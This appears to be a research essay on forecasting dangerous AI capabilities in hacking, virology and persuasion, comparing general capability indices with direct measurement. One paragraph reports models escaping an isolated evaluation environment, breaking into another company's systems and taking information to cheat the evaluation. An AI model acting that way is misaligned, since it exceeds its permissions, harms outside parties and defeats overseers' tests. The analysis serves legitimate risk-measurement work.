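Zero Energy also suggests measuring time and cost once success rates reach their ceiling. GPT-6 Astra already had a perfect success rate, but with GPT-6.2 Astra the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168, both reductions of more than 60%. A forecaster could extend those trends even though the success rate cannot rise further, and the price of an attack plausibly matters as much to criminals as whether a model can carry it out.

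### Trials with people

In biology, no simulation covers the work done at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues therefore tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that might have blocked their questions.

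The researchers chose completion of the three central tasks in advance as the main measure. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes in total, the trial couldn't measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

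Other results leaned in AI's favour. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached each of the 22 recorded steps except one. Pooling the evidence from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis only because so few people had completed the tasks, which is reason for some suspicion, but it uses far more of the data.

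The effect was modest, yet the same generation of models did better than specialists on virology questions. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, describes a study that falls between the two. Nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. The advantage from AI therefore seems to shrink as the work gets closer to the bench:

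- on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored about five times as high
- on a written plan, they had 4.7 times the odds of success
- in the laboratory, the estimates are 0.8 times for the three central tasks and 1.4 times for a typical one

The three studies used different people and measures, so the comparison is rough, but the difference in their results isn't hard to explain. As an invented example, suppose a project requires finding a sound method and then carrying it out. Over eight weeks, 80% of people find the method online without a model, and 95% find it with a model's help. Only 10% of those who find it have the manual skill to finish. The model then raises overall success from 8% to 9.5%, a difference that a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss. A timed test of the same knowledge could show a huge gap, because participants don't have eight weeks to search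 for an answer.

Evidence from the trial fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the task that involved assembling genetic material, the models often gave wrong answers that the novices couldn't easily spot. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think less of the models' help, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have been useful.

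How reassuring is the result? Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

One suggestion is to make a trial large enough to detect the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, such as 5. The laboratory trial is informative by that standard, because its intervals end at 2.62, below 5. But nobody has established that 5 is the right threshold. If many people were trying to make a biological weapon, a doubling of their success rate would be alarming, and the trial can't rule that out.

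A trial with novices also can't show how much AI helps people who already have skills and equipment. CSIS gives the example of expert researchers who used AI to design the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. A trial with experts would have a smaller pool of possible participants and a stronger comparison group.

Such trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. By November 2026, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 24 points above that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the trial's last weeks. The trial is good evidence about the models it tested, but attackers can now use more capable ones.

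### Harm that has already happened

Actual harm is the most relevant evidence, but it is available only after someone has suffered. The NCSC described the attacks it was seeing in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that lets a model run an attack, originally made for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

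The agency said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The tools made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. The attacks were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Zero Energy represents a very different danger, a model that finds its own way into a well-secured network. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the first success on Zero Energy would not have been predicting the attacks that companies were reporting that autumn.

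Availability may be a better guide to when attacks rise. Lyptus estimated that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months in hacking, and the rise in attacks began about five months after Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones. The similar timing is suggestive, but this is only one case, and new skills reportedly played little part in it, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

Observed harm is also difficult to turn into data. "A marked rise" has no number attached, and nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Victims have to notice an attack, report it and recognise that AI was involved. Reports arrive at different speeds for different parts of the problem. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials pointed to a surge in the discovery of software flaws but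 said experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later the agency published its account of AI-assisted attacks. If defenders respond to a warning in time, the harm never appears in the record, even though the capability was real.

An accident in July 2026 provided more direct evidence that hacking skill carries over from tests to real systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Although it is a single case, the incident removes much of the doubt about whether models succeed only against artificial targets. It also shows a limit on how realistic tests can be, because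 giving a capable model more freedom requires stronger containment.

### From measurements to forecasts

Forecasters turn such measurements into predictions by extending a trend or by asking people for their judgment. For a time horizon, the trend has the form

horizon after t months = h₀ × 2^(t ÷ d)

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 wants to know when a model will reach 40 hours, an expert's working week, on tasks like those in the Lyptus suite. Three reasonable calculations give very different dates:

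- Starting from 3.1 hours, the horizon with two million tokens, 40 hours is log₂(40 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 3.7 doublings away. At 5.7 months each, that takes 21 months, until November 2027.
- Starting from 10.5 hours, the horizon with ten million tokens, it is 1.9 doublings away. That takes 11 months, until January 2027, if the doubling time is the same at the larger budget.
- Starting from 3.1 hours but using the doubling time since 2019, 9.8 months, it takes 36 months, until February 2029.

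The dates span more than two years, and all of the calculations assume a constant pace of progress. The forecaster has to decide how many tokens an attacker would buy and how much of the past is still relevant, because neither can be determined from the test results.

A trend that fits past models consistently can still fail to predict new ones. The Institute checked whether its estimate of 4.7 months depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But the next two models it reported on, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both well above the trend line. The Institute warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

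Trend extension also needs a series of comparable measurements, which knowledge tests and task suites can provide. Simulated networks produce short series that end abruptly, and a single large laboratory trial gives no trend. Forecasts of uplift and harm mostly have to rely on people's judgment.

A well-made forecasting question specifies an event, a deadline and a way to decide whether the event has happened. Each participant gives a probability or a date, and the organiser combines the forecasts, often by taking the median. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when a model would match a team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anyone can check those forecasts against a published score.

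Official warnings are usually less precise. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months, but did not say how large a rise would count as unprecedented. NCSC's *Cyber chief* is more definite, warning that AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure will come within two years. Scoring that forecast would still require a definition of "AI-powered". Attackers already use AI for routine work, so under a broad definition the forecast could come true without anything new happening.

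Human forecasters can use facts that no series of test results contains, such as an unreleased model, a planned release of open weights or a new defence. They can also estimate the probability of events that have never occurred. But outsiders can't easily inspect the reasoning behind a probability, and experts have the same thin evidence as everyone else. An expert who has seen only knowledge-test scores may expect far more uplift than one who has also read the laboratory trial.

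### The case for measuring the danger itself

The strongest reason to measure dangerous capabilities directly is that doing so has corrected both overestimates and underestimates based on less specific evidence. AI's virology scores, which were above the specialists' average, would have led many people to expect that it had already made novices dangerous in the laboratory. Only a laboratory trial could show that the effect was modest. In cybersecurity, exercises with known solutions gave little reason to expect that AI could do original research, but Zero Energy revealed that it could. A composite index would not have exposed either error, because the same rise in general capability can accompany a small change in one danger and a large change in another.

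Direct measurement also requires testers to specify whose capability they are measuring. The laboratory trial tested novices who had eight weeks and a full set of equipment. Someone who disagrees about the danger can name a condition that should have been different, such as more skilled participants or newer models, and another researcher can repeat the trial with that change.

Measuring what a model can really do requires a large token budget and good tools, but with these the model soon completes every task, and the test can no longer measure improvement. Restricting the budget keeps the test useful for longer but understates the danger. The Institute restricted the budget for its time horizon and allowed generous budgets for its simulated networks. That is a sensible division, but forecasters still lack a series that is both long and realistic, because the time horizon series is too low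 and the simulated network series is too short.

Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but calibrating them takes more expert time as models improve. An expert needs a working week to time a single 40-hour task. If horizons double every 5.7 months, the expert time needed to calibrate one task at the frontier quadruples in less than a year. Testers could estimate the times instead, which takes little work, but the Institute already does this for most of its tasks and acknowledges that its estimates may be too high or too low.

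### Estimating uplift without a trial

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to keep the relevance of human trials without repeating one for every model. Researchers would collect past trials and fit a regression, a formula that relates the uplift in each trial to the model's scores on public benchmarks:

U ≈ β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

Here each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one extra point on that benchmark. Developers would use a new model's scores to predict its uplift within days of its release. They would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crossed a set threshold.

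The idea is attractive because benchmark scores are plentiful, but uplift trials are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations, only five of which report a ratio. The ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5, for tasks as different as planning an attack and answering research questions. Several evaluations had only a handful of participants or teams in each group, and only one has public data. A formula with several coefficients could fit so few results almost perfectly by chance and still fail on the next model.

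The results also disagree. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, while a later company report gives 1.5 for the same model and kind of task. Benchmark scores can't explain the difference, because the model didn't change. Most of the listed studies also measured written work. A regression fitted to them would predict uplift in writing plans, which the laboratory trial suggests is a poor substitute for uplift in carrying them out.

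New models usually score higher than any model in the past trials, so the regression would also have to extrapolate beyond the observed range. If a benchmark has saturated, its score will stay the same even if uplift keeps rising. Spot checks would catch some of these errors, but only as quickly as researchers can run a trial.

Vaccaro and colleagues expect the best predictors to differ by type of danger. For biology, they suggest graduate-level exams combined with a measure of how reliably a model follows instructions, and for cybersecurity, coding tests combined with exercises in writing attack code. If they are right, a general index would predict both dangers less well than these combinations.

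## How much of a dangerous capability does general capability explain?

A forecaster can use a general index to predict a dangerous capability only if that capability closely tracks general capability. Few models have been tested on hacking or virology, so most of the evidence on how capabilities correlate comes from ordinary benchmarks.

Epoch AI took 15 benchmarks and checked, for every pair, whether the models that rank high on one also rank high on the other. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that one order gives no information about the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a mathematics test predicts the ranking on a coding test almost as well as another coding test does. These correlations are strong, but the square of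 0.68 is 0.46, so the ranking on one benchmark accounts for a little under half of the variation in the ranking on a benchmark from another category.

The index correlates more strongly with individual benchmarks (median 0.90) than the benchmarks do with each other. This is partly automatic, because each benchmark is an input to the index. The lowest correlation with the index was 0.46, and a forecaster can't know in advance whether a dangerous capability will correlate with the index as strongly as the typical benchmark or as weakly as the lowest one.

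Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of benchmark scores from late 2025. The first component captured about half the variance. It is a weighted sum of the scores in which the main benchmarks all had positive weights of similar size, which fits the idea that it measures general capability. The second component was high for models that are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at video and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. This component was barely distinguishable from chance, and the others looked like noise.

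The unexplained half is therefore partly measurement error and partly real differences between models, such as those that follow from Anthropic's emphasis on agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

### Separating ability from age

Scores that all rise with time will correlate even if the abilities behind them have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that every company has two teams working on two unrelated skills, and each team adds 10 points a year to its own score. Each score also varies at random around its trend, with a standard deviation of 5 points. For models released evenly over five years, the trend alone produces a standard deviation of 50 ÷ √12 ≈ 14.4 points, so the correlation between the two skills is

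14.4² ÷ (14.4² + 5²) ≈ 0.89

For models released within a single year, the trend contributes only 2.9 points and the correlation falls to 0.25. The correlation is zero for models released on the same day.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its own figures have this problem. METR's time horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the related concern that researchers design benchmarks around the models of the day. They have little use for a test that all current models pass or all fail, so they tend to build tests on which scores are about to rise. Some of the trends that benchmarks share may come from this habit and not from a shared ability.

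Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that benchmark scores still share a common factor, though a weaker one, after the effect of time is removed. The study used 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, but removing its effect lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%.

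Adjusting for release date doesn't remove the effect of model size. Companies offer large, expensive models and small, cheap ones at the same time, and the large ones are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 a general score of 156 and GPT-5.4 Nano, released 12 days later, a score of 146, so it is easy to guess that GPT-5.4 is the better hacker. Forecasters of dangerous capabilities need to know whether models with the same release date and the same general score still differ in the dangerous domain.

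The common factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. But the later group contains only four models.

A correlation based on so few models can easily disappear when more are added. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an example from R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of AI agents' actions and judges whether they were safe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated at 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. For the same 20 models, a measure that gives equal weight to harmless and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. So even on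 a single test, the estimate of how much general ability explains can depend on the scoring rule.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, as long as developers keep doing what they have been doing. The predictions differ when developers change what they train for:

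| | If developers start training for hacking | If developers stop training for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Deep world | Hacking improves only as much as everything else | Hacking keeps improving along with everything else |
| Contingent world | Hacking jumps and the index barely moves | Hacking stalls while the index keeps rising |

If capabilities improve together because they share an underlying cause, a forecast of a dangerous capability based on a general index is fairly reliable. If they improve together because developers choose to work on all of them, the forecast holds only while those priorities stay the same, so it is partly a forecast of business decisions.

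Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training tasks suggests the same, although they might pay for these tasks even if the training transferred well to other work. A benchmark unlike anything in the models' training data would be a cleaner test, but outsiders don't know what those data contain.

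Some skills also overlap. Writing attack code takes programming ability, so training a model only for ordinary programming will probably still make it better at hacking. Knowledge of virology doesn't overlap with programming in this way, so general capability may explain more of some dangerous capabilities than of others.

### Mythos Preview and the Cyber ECI

Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best data. The general index includes almost no hacking tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI. *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method. Epoch AI first refits the whole index with 34 extra cyber benchmarks, which places their difficulties on the general scale. It then keeps those difficulties fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

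An early version used about 15 benchmarks, including the AI Security Institute's exercises and simulated networks. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

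A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the public cyber results and put Mythos Preview less than one month ahead of trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. Most of the difference comes from the model version and the tests used. Some of the early results came from an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. The strongest evidence against a jump came from CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated. If so, it could hardly have shown a large difference. For the later estimate, Epoch AI could also use two newer, less saturated tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Direct measurement can therefore miss a jump of half a year if the tests are too easy or the testers have an unfinished version of the model.

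### How much of the jump was general?

Mythos Preview's lead in hacking counts against the general index only to the extent that the model was not equally far ahead in general capability. Epoch AI's September data include no general score for it, but outsiders have estimated one. *How good is Mythos?* reports a calculation from the published benchmark results and Epoch AI's public code. It also reports a variant that replaces SWE-bench Verified, which has many faulty problems, with the more reliable SWE-bench Pro and adds a few missing benchmarks. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, gives a much larger lead:

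| General measure | Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | What remains of its seven-month lead in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Public index, estimated | about 1 month (−1 to 3.7) | about 6 months |
| Public index, estimated with changed benchmarks | about 2 months (0.3 to 4.5) | about 5 months |
| AECI | 5 to 7 months | 0 to 2 months |

General capability explains one or two months of the seven-month lead in hacking on the public index, and at least five on Anthropic's index. These estimates are uncertain. The lead in hacking could be as small as three months, and the general lead on the public index could be larger than that, so general capability might explain nearly all of the lead in hacking even on the public index.

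The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the disagreement. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and calls their selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less impressive. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress at the top of the public index depends more on mathematics. If that is right, much of the hacking skill that the public index does not explain is skill at long programming tasks, which a different general index would have captured.

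The AECI should not get full credit for predicting the jump in hacking, for two reasons. First, its trend line runs only through Anthropic's models, which had been behind the competition. On the public index, Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points below the frontier trend when it came out in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below it in February, so some of Mythos Preview's gain was catching up. Second, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's internal benchmarks include hacking tests. If they do, the AECI and the Cyber ECI agree partly because they are based on some of the same evidence.

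The ideal comparison would be between two models with the same release date and general score, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come close. GPT-5.5 had a general score of 158.7, and the estimates for Mythos Preview are 160.4 and 161.5. At 14 points a year, that gap is about one and a half to two and a half months of progress. In hacking, the gap was about three and a half months after allowing for the 16 days between their releases. That leaves only one or two months that could be specific to hacking, and the intervals are so wide that the true figure could be zero.

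Both models were further ahead in hacking than in general capability. GPT-5.5 was slightly below the general frontier trend when it came out. This may mean that progress in hacking capability as a whole was speeding up in spring 2026, at two companies at once. A forecaster who used the public index that spring would have underestimated the best models' hacking skills by several months, but would have ranked the two models correctly.

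The index does better when models are further apart. CyScenarioBench, from Irregular, requires a model to complete a simulated operation from start to finish. These are the success rates that Epoch AI collected, next to each model's general score:

| Model | Release or announcement | General score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 152.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 0% |
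| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 161 | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 36.7% |

The score for Mythos 5 is that of Claude Fable 5, another configuration of the same model. Unlike the release dates, the general scores put the models in the right order. Muse Spark and Mythos Preview appeared a day apart, but one never succeeded and the other succeeded in more than a quarter of its runs. Five models, three of them from one company, are a small sample, but the result suggests that an index can identify models that are far from dangerous, even if it can't show which of two leading models is better at hacking.

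A later pair of models gives less support to the index. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card, a published document on a model's abilities and risks. Opus 5 had a general score of 161.6, within a point of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5.1 is a newer version that isn't in the September data, so its general score may also have been higher than Opus 5's. But if the update barely changed that score, the two models have similar general scores and very different hacking skills.

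### Why a domain index can't show long-run growth

The Cyber ECI can show that one model has jumped ahead of others, but it can't show whether hacking has improved faster than mathematics over several years, because Epoch AI bases the difficulty of hacking tests on models' general scores. If models with a general score of 150 typically get half marks on a hacking test, the test's difficulty is about 150, and any model that gets half marks on it receives a cyber score of about 150. This would happen whether hacking skill had barely improved for years or had improved enormously. This is why Epoch AI warns that all the domain indices rise at the pace of the general one.

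To compare long-run growth, forecasters need a unit that doesn't depend on the general index, such as the hours an expert would need to do the same tasks. By that measure, the AI Security Institute's doubling times show that hacking and software skills grew at similar rates until February 2026. This gives some support to using general progress to predict hacking skill over several years. Predictions for individual models can still be far off, because a model can be half a year ahead of a fairly steady trend.

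### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Even hacking involves more than one ability. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't want. Most of the tests in the Cyber ECI measure exploit writing. ExploitBench, for example, describes 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores models on how far they get towards running code of their own choosing. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits.

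Mythos Preview's advance in finding flaws is harder to judge, because every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code is saturated. But disclosures of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Bogaart and colleagues report that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

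Those organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage to Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. A several-fold increase in searching can produce a similar increase in discoveries even if the model hasn't improved. The startup AISLE says even small open models recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

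The curl project provides a better comparison, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools to check their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. Finding and exploiting flaws are connected here, since a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real.

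If earlier models could already find flaws but seldom exploit them, weak exploitation was limiting attackers. Better exploitation would then increase the danger by more than an average of the two skills would indicate. A cyber index that averages them hides this, just as a general index hides hacking ability by averaging it with other skills.

### Biology

Scores on biology knowledge tests have closely followed general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) extracted a general capability factor from dozens of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks and compared it with their results on safety tests. One of those tests, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Models with more general capability scored higher on it. The models in the study are now old, and they differed so much in size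 that some relationship was almost inevitable. But the pattern continued in 2025, when OpenAI's o3, a general model, outscored human specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The link between general and dangerous capability appears to depend on what developers include in the training data. Developers train on much the same collections of text, which include a lot of biology, so a model that absorbs more of the text learns more biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. These models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about such threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities, so the two groups would have scored about the same on an index of ordinary benchmarks. However, the filtered models could still use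 dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

The modest results of Hong and colleagues' trial suggest that the link between the index and practical help in a laboratory is even weaker. So a forecaster could use the index to predict every knowledge score correctly and still be badly wrong about uplift.

This gap may widen because some results are harder for developers to check than others. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up since reasoning models arrived may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works, while a laboratory may need days or weeks to learn whether advice about growing cells worked. An index built largely from mathematics and programming could therefore track progress in hacking but overstate progress in laboratory work.

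### Persuasion

Persuasion is a more direct test of the contingent view, because researchers have deliberately trained models for it. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people each discussed political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers measured how far people's opinions moved. The models varied widely in size and some had extra training in persuasion, so the researchers could estimate the effects of size and persuasion training separately.

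Larger models were more persuasive, but training made a bigger difference than size. Training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27%. With this training, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, became about as persuasive as OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the public index, Llama 3.1-8B scores 115 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. The training made up for this gap of about 14 points, which is a year of progress at the frontier's current rate. Anyone with modest resources could train an open model the same way.

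A forecast of persuasion based on a general capability index can fail, and continued general progress would not correct the error. The forecaster would be watching the leading models while someone made a much weaker one persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That inaccuracy affects the harm they could do, but no general score would show it.

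### Models without a general score

Some biological models don't appear on general indices. CSIS described working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, which came from versions of Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Evo's inputs and outputs are genetic code, so it can't be tested on coding, mathematics or common sense. Epoch AI warns that when specialised models do get a score, it may be misleadingly low.

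General progress still matters to this danger, because a capable general model could help an inexperienced person operate a specialised one. An index might track how good that help is, but it wouldn't measure improvements in the specialised model itself, so a forecast based on the index wouldn't change if a developer released a much better one.

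## How is a risk forecast derived from an index, and where does error enter?

For models that do have a general score, forecasters can turn a prediction of the index into a prediction about a danger in three steps:

1. Predict C, the index value of the best model on some future date, usually by extending the trend line.
2. Convert C into S, a measurement closer to the danger, such as the length of hacking task that a model can complete.
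3. Work out what the predicted S implies about a threshold, such as the chance that S will have passed 40 hours by that date.

The conversion requires some models with both an index value and a measured S. The forecaster fits a straight line through them:

S = a + bC + u

Here b is the rise in S for each extra index point, and a is the intercept. The residual, u, is the part of a model's S that its index value doesn't explain. It is positive for a model that hacks better than average for its index value. Nobody knows u for a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters normally set it to zero, its average among past models.

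If the measurement is a length of time, S is usually its logarithm, because time horizons have grown exponentially. An error in S then multiplies the predicted hours instead of adding to them.

### From capability units to hours

Ho and colleagues published a conversion from their capability units to METR's 50% time horizon. They fitted it to about 60% of the models that had both measurements, chosen at random, and kept the rest to check it. With the horizon in minutes, it is

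time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

In the conversion, capability accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons on the logarithmic scale (R² = 0.85). The researchers also tried to predict horizons from single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average horizon for every model, even though it tests software engineering, as do many of METR's tasks.

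GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, and the frontier was gaining 0.55 units a year. So:

- for GPT-5, 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 ≈ 5.20, and exp(5.20) ≈ 181 minutes, or about 3 hours
- a year later, at a capability of 3.20, the formula gives about 1,380 minutes, or 23 hours

A year's growth of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6. Because the conversion is exponential, the fairly narrow 95% interval for yearly growth, 0.45 to 0.67 units, becomes a multiplier of 5.3 to 11.8. The forecast for the following year therefore ranges from 16 to 36 hours, even if the conversion has no error.

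METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, about a quarter below the formula's figure. A forecaster who applied the same growth to the measured value would predict 17 hours instead of 23.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger residual. The news site Aigazine reported that Epoch AI had used the model's index score to predict a horizon of about 2.6 hours, with a conversion whose R² was 0.92. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate as about five hours. The prediction was therefore too low by nearly a factor of two, or about four months of progress. A high R² doesn't rule out such errors, because it measures them relative to the spread of the data. METR's horizons range from seconds to hours, so a factor of two is small in comparison.

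Errors in the slope matter more the further ahead the forecast goes. If the true slope were 10% lower, the horizon would grow 6.2-fold in one year instead of 7.6-fold, and about 240-fold in three years instead of 440-fold. Ho and colleagues extended the forecast to October 2028 and got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Rounding also matters at that distance, because the formula gives 11 weeks of round-the-clock time for a capability of 4.4 and 17 weeks for 4.5.

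The index values can also change after the forecast. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, fitted separate conversions from the AECI to METR's 50% and 80% horizons. The 50% conversion had an R² above 0.99. The 80% conversion predicted a horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR then measured 3 hours 6 minutes, but it tested an early version of the model, while the AECI value was for the version Anthropic launched, so the comparison doesn't show whether the conversion failed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it apparently recalculated the whole index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. A later post on the blog, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, reported that the same method now predicted 4.6 hours for Mythos Preview, a sixth less than before for the same model.

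### Adding up the errors

If the separate errors are unrelated to each other, their variances (average squared errors) add up:

error variance of the index-derived forecast ≈ b² × Var(error in C) + Var(u) + error from a and b

The last term arises because the forecaster has only a limited number of models from which to estimate the line. For an ordinary least-squares fit it equals

Var(u) × (1/n + (C* − C̄)² ÷ Σ(Cᵢ − C̄)²)

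where n is the number of models used for the conversion, Cᵢ are their index values, C̄ is the average of those values, and C* is the index value in the forecast. The term grows with the square of the distance between C* and the models already tested.

A direct forecaster fits a line through S against time, and the formula for the error has the same form:

error variance of the direct forecast = Var(v) × (1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

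Here v is the scatter of results around the domain's own trend, n is the number of results, tᵢ are their dates, t̄ is the average date, and t* is the date of the forecast.

An invented case shows how the two compare. Let S count doublings of a hacking time horizon, and suppose that:

- five index points are worth one doubling, and the index gains 14 points a year
- the index forecaster has 13 record-setting models, spread evenly over two years, which scatter around the index trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, or 0.4 doublings
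- u has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings
- the direct forecaster has five results from the past year, one every three months

The scatter v combines the scatter of the index with u, so its variance is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. For a forecast one year after the last result, the formulas give:

| Method | Error variance | Typical error in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the five hacking results | 2.50 | factor of 3.0 |
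| Index, with a conversion fitted to the same five models | 2.03 | factor of 2.7 |
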